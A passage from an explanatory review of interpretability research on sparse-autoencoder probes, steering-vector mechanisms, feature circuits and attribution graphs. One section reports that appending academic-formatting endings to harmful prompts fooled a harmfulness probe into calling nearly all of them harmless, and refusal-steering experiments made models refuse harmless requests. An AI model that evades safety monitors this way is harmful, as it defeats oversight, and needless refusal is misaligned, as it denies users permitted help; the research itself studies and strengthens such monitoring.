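| SAE features of the fine-tuned Gemma, readable only | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |

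The readable detector scored nearly 10 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the COLING test set, and discarding the unreadable features lowered the score very little. But the advantage seems to have come from using the original model, since SAE features of the fine-tuned model generalised as badly as the fine-tuned detector (last row). An ordinary probe on the original model's activations might have done just as well, but the comparison did not include one.

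The study does show that a probe can be both readable and accurate. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found more of a trade-off for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. The SAE probe was less accurate than the raw probe, but it had only a few large weights and the rest were near zero, whereas the raw probe spread its weight over thousands of coordinates. However, even a short list of features is hard to interpret if the features are poorly described. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

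### Finding out what a probe relies on

Researchers can also use a dictionary to inspect an ordinary probe, which keeps its full accuracy. The probe score splits exactly into contributions from the features and a remainder that the SAE failed to reconstruct:

$$w\cdot h + b = \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot(h-\hat{h}) + b$$

Suppose a probe for harmful requests was trained on data in which only the harmless prompts were questions. A user then asks, "How can I get into my neighbour's house unseen?"

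| Feature | Activation $z_i$ | Alignment $w\cdot d_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into buildings | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Question mark | 4 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| Everything else | | | 0.2 |
| Probe score | | | −0.4 |

The negative score means "harmless", and the table shows that the question mark is to blame.

The dictionary features best aligned with a probe help explain the probe, but not necessarily the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, only 2 of the 16 features best aligned with the truth probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing well-aligned features outside that second group changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the features in both groups, but flipped fewer of the model's answers. The well-aligned features are still the right ones to examine when auditing a probe.

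The question mark example is based on a real case from Smith and colleagues, who noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They found that all the harmful prompts were instructions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before training their probes. The SAE therefore contributed to their ordinary probe's excellent score.

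Bricken and colleagues showed how much such a cue can affect a probe. In their probe on dictionary features, instructions about academic formatting counted as evidence of harmlessness. They wrote three endings with such instructions, such as a request for an abstract of up to 150 words, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The probe classified almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless, and the endings also worked against the probe on raw activations. Endings based on the raw probe's most heavily weighted coordinates, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had far less effect.

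Single coordinates are a weak alternative, though, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a better one in ordinary logistic regression. In a dataset of human and AI text, an SAE feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the team ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most to punctuation.

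They found the same thing with CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and the labels often turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels. Logistic regression exposed the same kind of error. The single feature did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two methods had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the rest.

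Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE method considerably easier, because public tools already show what each feature responds to. They also expect their simpler method to miss a cue that is only the second or third most important, because it relies on the probe's total score. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting text classifiers in this way. For each feature, it shows the texts that activate it, the classifier's errors on those texts, and how the predictions change with the feature's activation.

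Making a probe more robust may not require identifying the spurious cue it relies on. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales the activations before training so that they vary equally in every direction. This made probes rely less on spurious cues without a dictionary, extra labels or prior knowledge of the cue, but it doesn't reveal what was wrong with the data.

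### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these mixed results follow a pattern. SAEs tend to do worse when the researcher names the concept in advance, as with harmful intent, because the researcher can then use labels to train a probe directly on activations, which contain more information than the SAE's reconstruction. They are more useful when the researcher is trying to find out what the concept is, as with the question mark, because a dictionary lists candidates that nobody had to think of first.

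Their main example is a study of which headlines attract readers. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and people rated them as more helpful.

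Discovery also doesn't require features to be as accurate as detection does. A feature for "surprise" that is active on only half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector. But once it has led researchers to consider surprise as a hypothesis, they can label the headlines themselves and test it without the SAE. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this won't satisfy people who think the most important tasks involve known concepts. Monitoring a model for harmful requests is one such task.

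## What does a steering vector do inside the model?

To validate a steering vector mechanistically, researchers must trace which components carry its effect from the point where it is added to the model's output. To claim that the vector also reveals how the model handles the concept, they need evidence that the model uses the same path without steering. Most studies so far have traced only the added vector's path.

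### Patching a steered run

In their study of refusal, Cheng and colleagues patch between a steered and an unsteered run on the same prompt. The two runs are identical up to the steering layer, so every later difference comes from the vector. They estimate the importance of the connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$ as

$$(u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}})\cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\text{strength } i\alpha/T}$$

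This is attribution patching with integrated gradients, using $m$ as the metric. The steps between the two runs are $T=10$ evenly spaced steering strengths, up to the full value $\alpha$.

For example, suppose someone asks for a name for a cat. The unsteered model starts with "How", while the model steered towards refusal starts with "I". At this position, $m$ is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "How". Both runs receive "I" as the first token of the answer before the next token is compared. Cheng and colleagues repeat this through the whole response, skip the positions where both runs predict the same token, and average over the rest. They use only prompts on which steering worked, so the resulting circuits can't explain why steering sometimes fails.

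A circuit counted as faithful if it recovered 85 per cent of the steering effect while every other connection kept its unsteered value. Faithful circuits needed about 10 per cent of the connections after the steering layer in Gemma 2 2B, 11 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and 8 per cent in Qwen 3 8B. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect by themselves. The effect is therefore fairly localised, but the Qwen circuit still has about 16,100 connections, far too many for a person to read as an algorithm.

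Cheng and colleagues also compared three refusal vectors for the same layer of Gemma and Llama. The first was the mean difference. They trained the second to make desired responses more likely, and the third to make them more likely relative to undesired ones. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent. Each vector's circuit also recovered most of the effect of the other two, whereas a random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent.

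One explanation is that the vectors differ mainly in ways that don't matter. When the team deleted the least important coordinates from each vector, the remaining ones overlapped more than chance would predict. But two vectors could also send different information along the same connections, which comparing circuits would not reveal. The vectors also weren't fully independent, because the training data for the second and third included responses the model wrote while steered with the first.

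Other work confirms that quite different vectors can have similar effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies vectors that give a codename the meaning of something real, such as making "City 12345" stand for London. The obvious choice of vector, the activation for the real thing minus the activation for the codename, works well in early layers. But the trained vectors had very low similarity to it, and training again from a different random seed produced yet another direction.

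### What a head copies and where it attends

A steering vector can affect an attention head in two ways. It can change what the head copies from each token, which depends on the head's value and output matrices, or it can change how much attention each token gets, which depends on the query and key matrices.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and let $W_{OV}$ be the product of the value and output matrices. Before the head reads the stream, the model multiplies each activation by a scale factor $c_j$ and by learned weights $\gamma$, coordinate by coordinate. If the experimenter adds $\alpha s$ at every token, the head's output is

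$$\sum_j A_{ij}c_j\,(h_j\odot\gamma)W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}c_j\Big)(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$$

The first term is the ordinary output, apart from changes in scale and attention. The second is the vector's direct effect through the values. Its direction, $(s\odot\gamma)W_{OV}$, is the same for every prompt, and Cheng and colleagues call it the head's steering value vector.

The direct effect hardly depends on where the head attends. Suppose a head reads three tokens, each with a scale factor of 1, and steering adds the same vector $q$ to what the head copies from each. With attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output changes by $0.5q + 0.3q + 0.2q = q$. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it also changes by $q$.

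The attention pattern depends on a score for each pair of tokens. Leaving out the rescaling and the encoding of token positions, the score is

$$(h_i+\alpha s)W_{QK}(h_j+\alpha s)^\top = h_iW_{QK}h_j^\top + \alpha h_iW_{QK}s^\top + \alpha sW_{QK}h_j^\top + \alpha^2 sW_{QK}s^\top$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The terms $\alpha h_iW_{QK}s^\top$ and $\alpha^2 sW_{QK}s^\top$ are the same for every token $j$ that the head could attend to. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the attention weights, so the vector can move attention from one token to another only through $\alpha sW_{QK}h_j^\top$. The algebra doesn't show how large that term is.

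Cheng and colleagues measured its importance by freezing parts of the model's computation. At each step of the response, they ran the model without steering, stored all the attention patterns, and imposed them on the steered run. They did the same with the value vectors. In two further tests, they removed only the steering vector's direct contribution to the attention heads' values or to the MLPs' inputs. The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests when steered to do so. The last column averages the loss over this test and a second one, in which the vector pushed the models in the opposite direction.

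| Restriction on the steered run | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Attention patterns frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00 |
| No direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00 |
| No direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17 |

The losses that the paper reports as percentages are differences between rates, in percentage points. Freezing the attention patterns removed about 10 per cent of steering's original effect, and freezing the values removed about 72 per cent. By either measure, steering worked mainly through what the heads copied. The direct effect on the MLPs was nearly as important as the direct effect on the values, though the study hardly examines what the MLPs do with the vector. The losses add up to more than 100 per cent of the original effect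 because the routes overlap.

This result may depend on adding the vector at every token, since no attention head then has to move it to the end of the prompt. In an unsteered model, the words that make a request harmful might be in the middle of the prompt, and heads would have to attend to them. Attention patterns could therefore matter much more for ordinary refusals than for steered ones.

The steering value vectors can also make an unreadable steering vector easier to interpret. One trained vector for Gemma had top output tokens such as "httphttps", which are meaningless here. After the vector passed through a head in layer 16, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". These readings are only suggestive because the researchers picked the words shown from each head's top 20 tokens.

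### Vectors for reasoning and other tasks

A steering vector can have a simpler mechanism than its label suggests. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They froze the model's weights, added one vector at one layer, and rewarded correct answers.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a steering vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. No later layer can process this vector, so it acts directly on the logits. It mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

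A vector added one layer earlier worked differently. In Qwen, it kept more than half of its gain when it was added after the last attention layer, just before the MLP. Also adding it to the value input of a single head recovered the rest, while adding it to any one head's query or key input had little effect. In Llama, the vector kept about 70 per cent of its gain without passing through attention, but no single head accounted for the rest. In Qwen, as in the refusal results, values mattered more than attention patterns. But Sinii and colleagues traced components only in the last layer, and Cheng and colleagues point out that people usually steer in the middle of a model.

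Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. These vectors also worked mainly through the heads' value and output matrices, and a few heads mattered most. Later layers transformed the vectors in a largely linear way, rotating those added early towards the directions of the relevant answers and mostly just enlarging those added late.

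The same vector can also act through different circuits depending on the question. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added vectors for 500 concepts to Gemma 3 27B and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A set of "gate" features promoted the default answer, "No". Some vectors activated other features soon after the injection that suppressed the gates. Naming the injected concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

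*Steering Awareness* (2025) studies Gemma 2 9B after fine-tuning to report injected vectors. It finds that later layers rotate the vectors towards a shared direction, but finds no small group of attention heads that the ability requires. The researchers fitted a linear map (plus a constant) to this rotation and used it to predict what a vector would become by layer 41. Injecting the prediction at that layer gave a 0.50 probability of a report, compared with 0.33 for the original vector and 0.31 for noise of the same size.

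### Vectors that steer backwards

Most steering vectors are mean differences. Adding one can suppress the concept it detects, though people generally assume it will promote that concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports many exceptions to this assumption, using mean differences in the outputs of single attention heads for five concepts in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B separated texts with and without the concept with an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's multiple-choice answers favour wealth less.

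This inversion could happen if a component writes against a concept whenever the concept is present, as MLP 9 did in the earlier sentiment example. The component's output would then reveal the concept, but adding more of that output would suppress the concept. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found a head in Gemma that worked against refusal steering, and its steering value vector became readable only after they reversed its sign. Torop and colleagues don't identify what causes the inversion, but they found some evidence of it in later heads.

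Their test steers one head at several strengths and records the outputs of later heads that also detect the concept. For each later head, it measures how far the output moves along that head's own concept vector as the strength rises. A positive average means the later heads respond as if the concept were present, and a negative average means they respond as if it were absent. On 45 inverted and 45 ordinary vectors, this average separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 82 per cent of them correctly. The experiment used only the three strongest vectors of each kind for every pair of model and concept, so it doesn't show how common inverted vectors are, and weaker ones may be harder to classify.

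The score is also useful in practice because it doesn't require the model to generate any text. Inference-Time Intervention, an established steering method, steers the heads that detect a concept best, on the assumption that they all need the same sign. Torop and colleagues reversed the vectors with negative scores, which improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent. The three experiments that didn't improve were all in Qwen.

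### How strength changes the effect

Even a vector with the right sign doesn't make every related word steadily more likely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this with a simplified model that turns each context into a vector and then into logits, with no layers in between. They assume that it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Adding $\alpha$ times a mean-difference vector then changes the probability of each token $z$ to

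$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Suppose we steer towards joy and the vocabulary has only three words:

| Word | $M$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=3$ | $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 1% | 6% | 60% | 94% |
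| glad | 1 | 9% | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| table | 0 | 90% | 74% | 13% | under 1% |

"Glad" becomes more likely at first, then less likely as probability shifts to "joyful". In general, a word's probability rises while its $M$ is above the current average and falls once the average exceeds it. Only the words with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely. The total probability of the target concept increases along an S-shaped curve.

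Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that weak steering increases the model's prediction error on its training data by an amount proportional to $\alpha^2$, so doubling a small $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the increase. Some increase is inevitable in this set-up because the model's predictions were perfect to begin with.

The simplified model assumes that every context contains one concept and that each concept has its own set of words. Experiments on eleven language models still showed the predicted rise and fall of individual words and, near zero steering strength, the predicted growth in error. The concept's probability mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions when the steered model got stuck on punctuation. A separate result shows that, because real transformers rescale the residual stream, a very strong vector outweighs everything else in it and the output stops depending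 on the prompt. A circuit measured at one strength may therefore not predict the vector's effect at another strength well.

### Splitting a steering vector into dictionary features

Another way to find out what a steering vector does is to pass it through an SAE and see which features become active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that this can be badly misleading. When they passed in a Gemma 2 2B steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the most active feature had an activation of 95.0. But the same feature was still the most active, at 89.1, when they gave the SAE a vector of zeros, and the two inputs shared four of their top five features.

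The cause is the constant that the SAE's encoder adds before computing which features are active. SAEs learn this constant from ordinary activations, which have large components present in nearly every text. Taking a mean difference cancels those components, so the constant has nothing to offset and activates features by itself. Lengthening the steering vector doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the missing components.

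A more basic problem is that an SAE can only give a feature a positive amount or zero. A steering vector can promote a concept partly by reducing the activity of other features. Of the features active on the team's contrasting prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the vector should contain a negative amount of each. An SAE may even replace a negative amount of one feature with a positive amount of another that points the opposite way. This happened with a feature typical of the prompts without corrigibility. The SAE reported a positive amount of a feature with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to it, although this second feature was rarely active on either set of prompts.

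Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the results. This gives the SAE the kind of input it was trained on and allows negative differences, but it combines the reconstruction errors of two decompositions. They had not yet tested whether a vector built this way steers like the original.

### Does the unsteered model use the same path?

Steering can reproduce only part of the computation that normally produces a behaviour. A refusal vector added at layer 15 replaces what earlier layers would have done to recognise a harmful request, so only the later layers can work as they do in an ordinary refusal. Cheng and colleagues found their circuits by comparing steered and unsteered runs, and didn't test whether the same connections carry refusals that the model produces without steering.

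Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made a more direct comparison. They began with an edit that the model clearly uses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed this bit in the activations but left the written text alone. If the model relied on the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

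It did so 80 per cent of the time under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent after edits of the same rank in random or unrelated directions. Changing the next move changed the predicted state accordingly, which would not have happened if the vector simply promoted one answer.

They then tried function vectors, which average the outputs of attention heads that help with a task. On the first set of rules, a function vector produced the intended next state 64 per cent of the time, which looked fairly similar to the success rate from editing the bit. But at most 13.4 per cent of the vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the subspace where they had made that edit. The vector therefore produced many of the same answers without directly writing the state as the edit did.

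The last experiment used two more ordinary tasks. Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, and the team tried to restore the right behaviour by changing activations at the final token. They took the natural activations from the same prompt with each example paired with its correct answer. The scores measure how much the model's preference for the right answer increased, where 1 is the increase from using the natural activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

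| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The full-size vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts. Inserting the model's natural state at that layer failed to produce the effect, which suggests that the vectors did not work by recreating that state. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one from a different task, did at least as well as the past-tense vector. In Llama, the effect was specific to the translation vector.

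Later layers continued to depend on the added vector. When Shih and colleagues subtracted it soon after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the early layers apparently hadn't converted it into a lasting representation of the task. This is compatible with the refusal results, where much of the loss in steering came from removing the vector's direct contribution to the values and MLPs of later layers.

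The experiment doesn't show that these models lack a natural representation of the task. The team chose layers where steering worked well, and at those layers the relevant information might still have been at the example tokens instead of the final one. In earlier work that Yang and colleagues describe, moving natural activations into a prompt with no examples did produce high accuracy at certain layers. The result also may not apply to refusal. Cheng and colleagues added their mean-difference vector at a strength of 1, so its length was the average natural difference between harmful and harmless prompts. But they added it at every token, including many where no such difference would normally occur.

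Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a more general difference between steered and natural activations. Under mild assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. This is because prompts form a countable set, while activations lie in a continuous space, so prompts miss almost all points in that space. But the result also holds for a steering vector too small to have a visible effect. Nor does it rule out a prompt whose activations are close enough to have the same effect on later layers.

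Comparing steering with an instruction in the prompt could show how similar the two are in practice. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an instruction as a change to the activations of the text that follows it, and separates the change accumulated up to a layer from the part that arises at that layer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that editing the activation of one existing token can give an attention head the same output as adding a token to the prompt, if everything else stays fixed. For refusal, researchers could find the connections through which a written instruction to refuse takes effect, and those that make the model refuse a harmful request without such an instruction. If disabling the steering circuit also stopped both kinds of refusal, while disabling random circuits of the same size did not, that would be good evidence of a shared path.

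## Can circuits built from dictionary features explain and correct behaviour?

The refusal circuits that Cheng and colleagues found had thousands of connections between attention heads and MLPs, with no indication of what information each connection carried. A feature circuit instead connects dictionary features, which people can label. The labels are a form of concept reading, while the links come from mechanism analysis and estimate how much one feature's activation affects another feature or the output. The labels and links need to be checked separately. A link's strength doesn't depend on how people label the features it connects, so a circuit can have accurate links and wrong labels.

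### Building a sparse feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, a model should prefer "does" to "do". They used SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. The method has four steps:

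1. Treat every feature activation at every token as a node, and treat every SAE error (the part of an activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct) as a node too.
2. Take two prompts that differ only in number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Use attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate how much the metric would change if a node took its value from the other prompt.
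3. Average the estimates over many pairs and keep only the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold. Do the same for the links between them.
4. On new pairs, fix everything outside the circuit at its average value and compute the circuit's faithfulness.

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and each unit of activation raises the metric by 0.5. Its estimated effect is 2, so it stays in the circuit if the threshold is below 2.

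Marks and colleagues found that circuits built from features needed about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma to explain most of the behaviour. With neurons as nodes, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it. They acknowledge that this comparison favours features, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The 2024 version of the paper reports that the errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in Pythia's activations, so even a small error can matter a lot for behaviour. They also tested only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones.

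Raising the threshold until 86 nodes were left in Pythia and 223 in Gemma made the circuits small enough to label by hand. Both circuits look like a sensible algorithm. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where a relative clause begins and ends, and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause. But each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means that these readable circuits account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

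Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of behaviours. They clustered a large collection of texts and built a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. In one cluster, Pythia continued sequences, for example by predicting "4" after three numbered steps. The circuit for this cluster contained two mechanisms, although the cluster seemed to involve a single skill. Some features handled succession in general, while others detected a repeated pattern such as "A3 … A" and copied the 3 forward. Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these circuits an important open problem.

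### Removing gender from a classifier

The same paper used feature circuits to correct a classifier, with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could classify every training example correctly by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

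Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and built a circuit of the features that contributed to its accuracy. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit irrelevant to profession. One of these irrelevant features promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then set the irrelevant features to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

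The table shows percentages on the balanced test set. A gender score of 50 means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
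| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
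| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using balanced labels. In Gemma, much of the improvement came from retraining. Removing 43 of the 46 features also made the classifier worse at recognising professions, and before retraining it did worse than the concept bottleneck, a classifier that sees only how similar a text's activations are to a set of concept vectors. In Pythia, the features that people chose by reading worked at least as well as those chosen automatically for their effect on gender accuracy. Choosing neurons automatically by the same measure worked badly, because the neurons that mattered most for gender were also useful for profession.

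The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to be a meaningful test. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia came from the SAE on the embeddings, where each activation depends on a single token. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for all 55. The post also reports a test without an SAE, in which pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies. A classifier trained on the edited texts reached 93.7 per cent using layer 1 of Pythia, but only 86.5 per cent using layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used. SHIFT with retraining therefore keeps an advantage at layer 4, but someone who only wanted a fair classifier could have used layer 1.

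Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas someone who reads a circuit might discover an unexpected cue. That would be the main advantage of SHIFT, but this experiment hardly tests it, because the people who judged the features had chosen the dataset and knew which cue it contained. A list of the words with the most influence on the classifier might also have revealed the cue. The post suggests harder tests, such as improving a probe for deception or removing sycophancy from a reward model (the model that scores answers during training). In such cases there might be no balanced test set, so it would be hard to tell whether the edit had worked.

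### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's attribution graphs use transcoder features instead of SAE features, and each graph explains the model's response to a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the model answers "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

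Even after pruning, the graph had too many nodes to read easily, so Lindsey and colleagues manually grouped features with related meanings and similar roles in the graph into "supernodes". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". They conclude that the model does reason in two steps but also uses a shortcut.

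After fixing the labels and groups, they tested this by inhibiting one group at a time in the original model, setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital.

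The final test replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. The researchers built a second graph for the same question about Oakland, took its California features, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". The same kind of swap worked with places that aren't US states, but some of these needed a stronger intervention.

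These interventions hold earlier layers at values the researchers set, so some direct effects between features necessarily match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, while "Sacramento" ended at 0.30 and "San" at 0.11. This is good evidence that the features can control which state's capital the model names. It is weaker evidence that they do so at their normal strength, which an interchange intervention with natural values would test directly. "San" begins the names of several Californian cities, so amplifying the California features this much may also have promoted Californian places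 in general.

Lindsey and colleagues also built a graph for a rhyming couplet in which the model ended the second line with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Tracing back from "rabbit", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The model therefore seems to have chosen possible rhymes in advance.

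### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this informally, and the published cases come from that quarter. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes can hide an entire step. If the transcoder had no features for Texas, the Dallas graph might contain an error node linked to "say Austin", and nobody could tell whether the missing step was "Texas" or something else. Missing features can also affect conclusions about planning in poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model might not have planned ahead, or the transcoder might have lacked the right features.

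Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis with frozen attention does not explain why heads attend to one word and not another. This might not matter much in the Dallas prompt, which names only one city. But if a prompt listed ten people and asked which of them owned a dog, finding the right person could be most of the task.

Sparse feature circuits don't have this gap, because they estimate a node's effect from a gradient through the whole model, including the attention patterns. But these estimates are all approximations, whereas the links in a transcoder graph are exact for the substitute model once attention is frozen.

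Hanna and colleagues point to later work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that brings attention into the graphs by adding SAEs for attention or for the residual stream. Such SAEs help because the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ is a product of the two activations. If an SAE rewrites both as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$h_i W_{QK} h_j^\top \approx \sum_{a,b} z_a(i)\, z_b(j)\; d_a W_{QK} d_b^\top$$

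This leaves out the SAE's errors, its constants and the encoding of token positions. A large term might pair a feature for "a capital comes next" at the end of the prompt with a "Texas" feature at "Dallas". But attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so a full explanation has to compare "Dallas" with the tokens the head could have attended to instead.

### Does a feature's label predict its effect?

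People usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, but those texts don't necessarily show its effect. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on "on" and on certain verbs. Someone might therefore label it as a grammatical feature of little interest, but its main effect is to make phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on" more likely in the words that follow.

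They developed two ways to improve such descriptions. The first, WeightLens, relies on a link between two transcoder features being the source's activation multiplied by a number that depends mostly on the weights. It searches the weights for the tokens and earlier features most strongly connected to a feature, then runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps those that activate the feature. This requires no collection of texts and no language model to write the labels. But it produced a description for only 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the features it could not describe depend on context.

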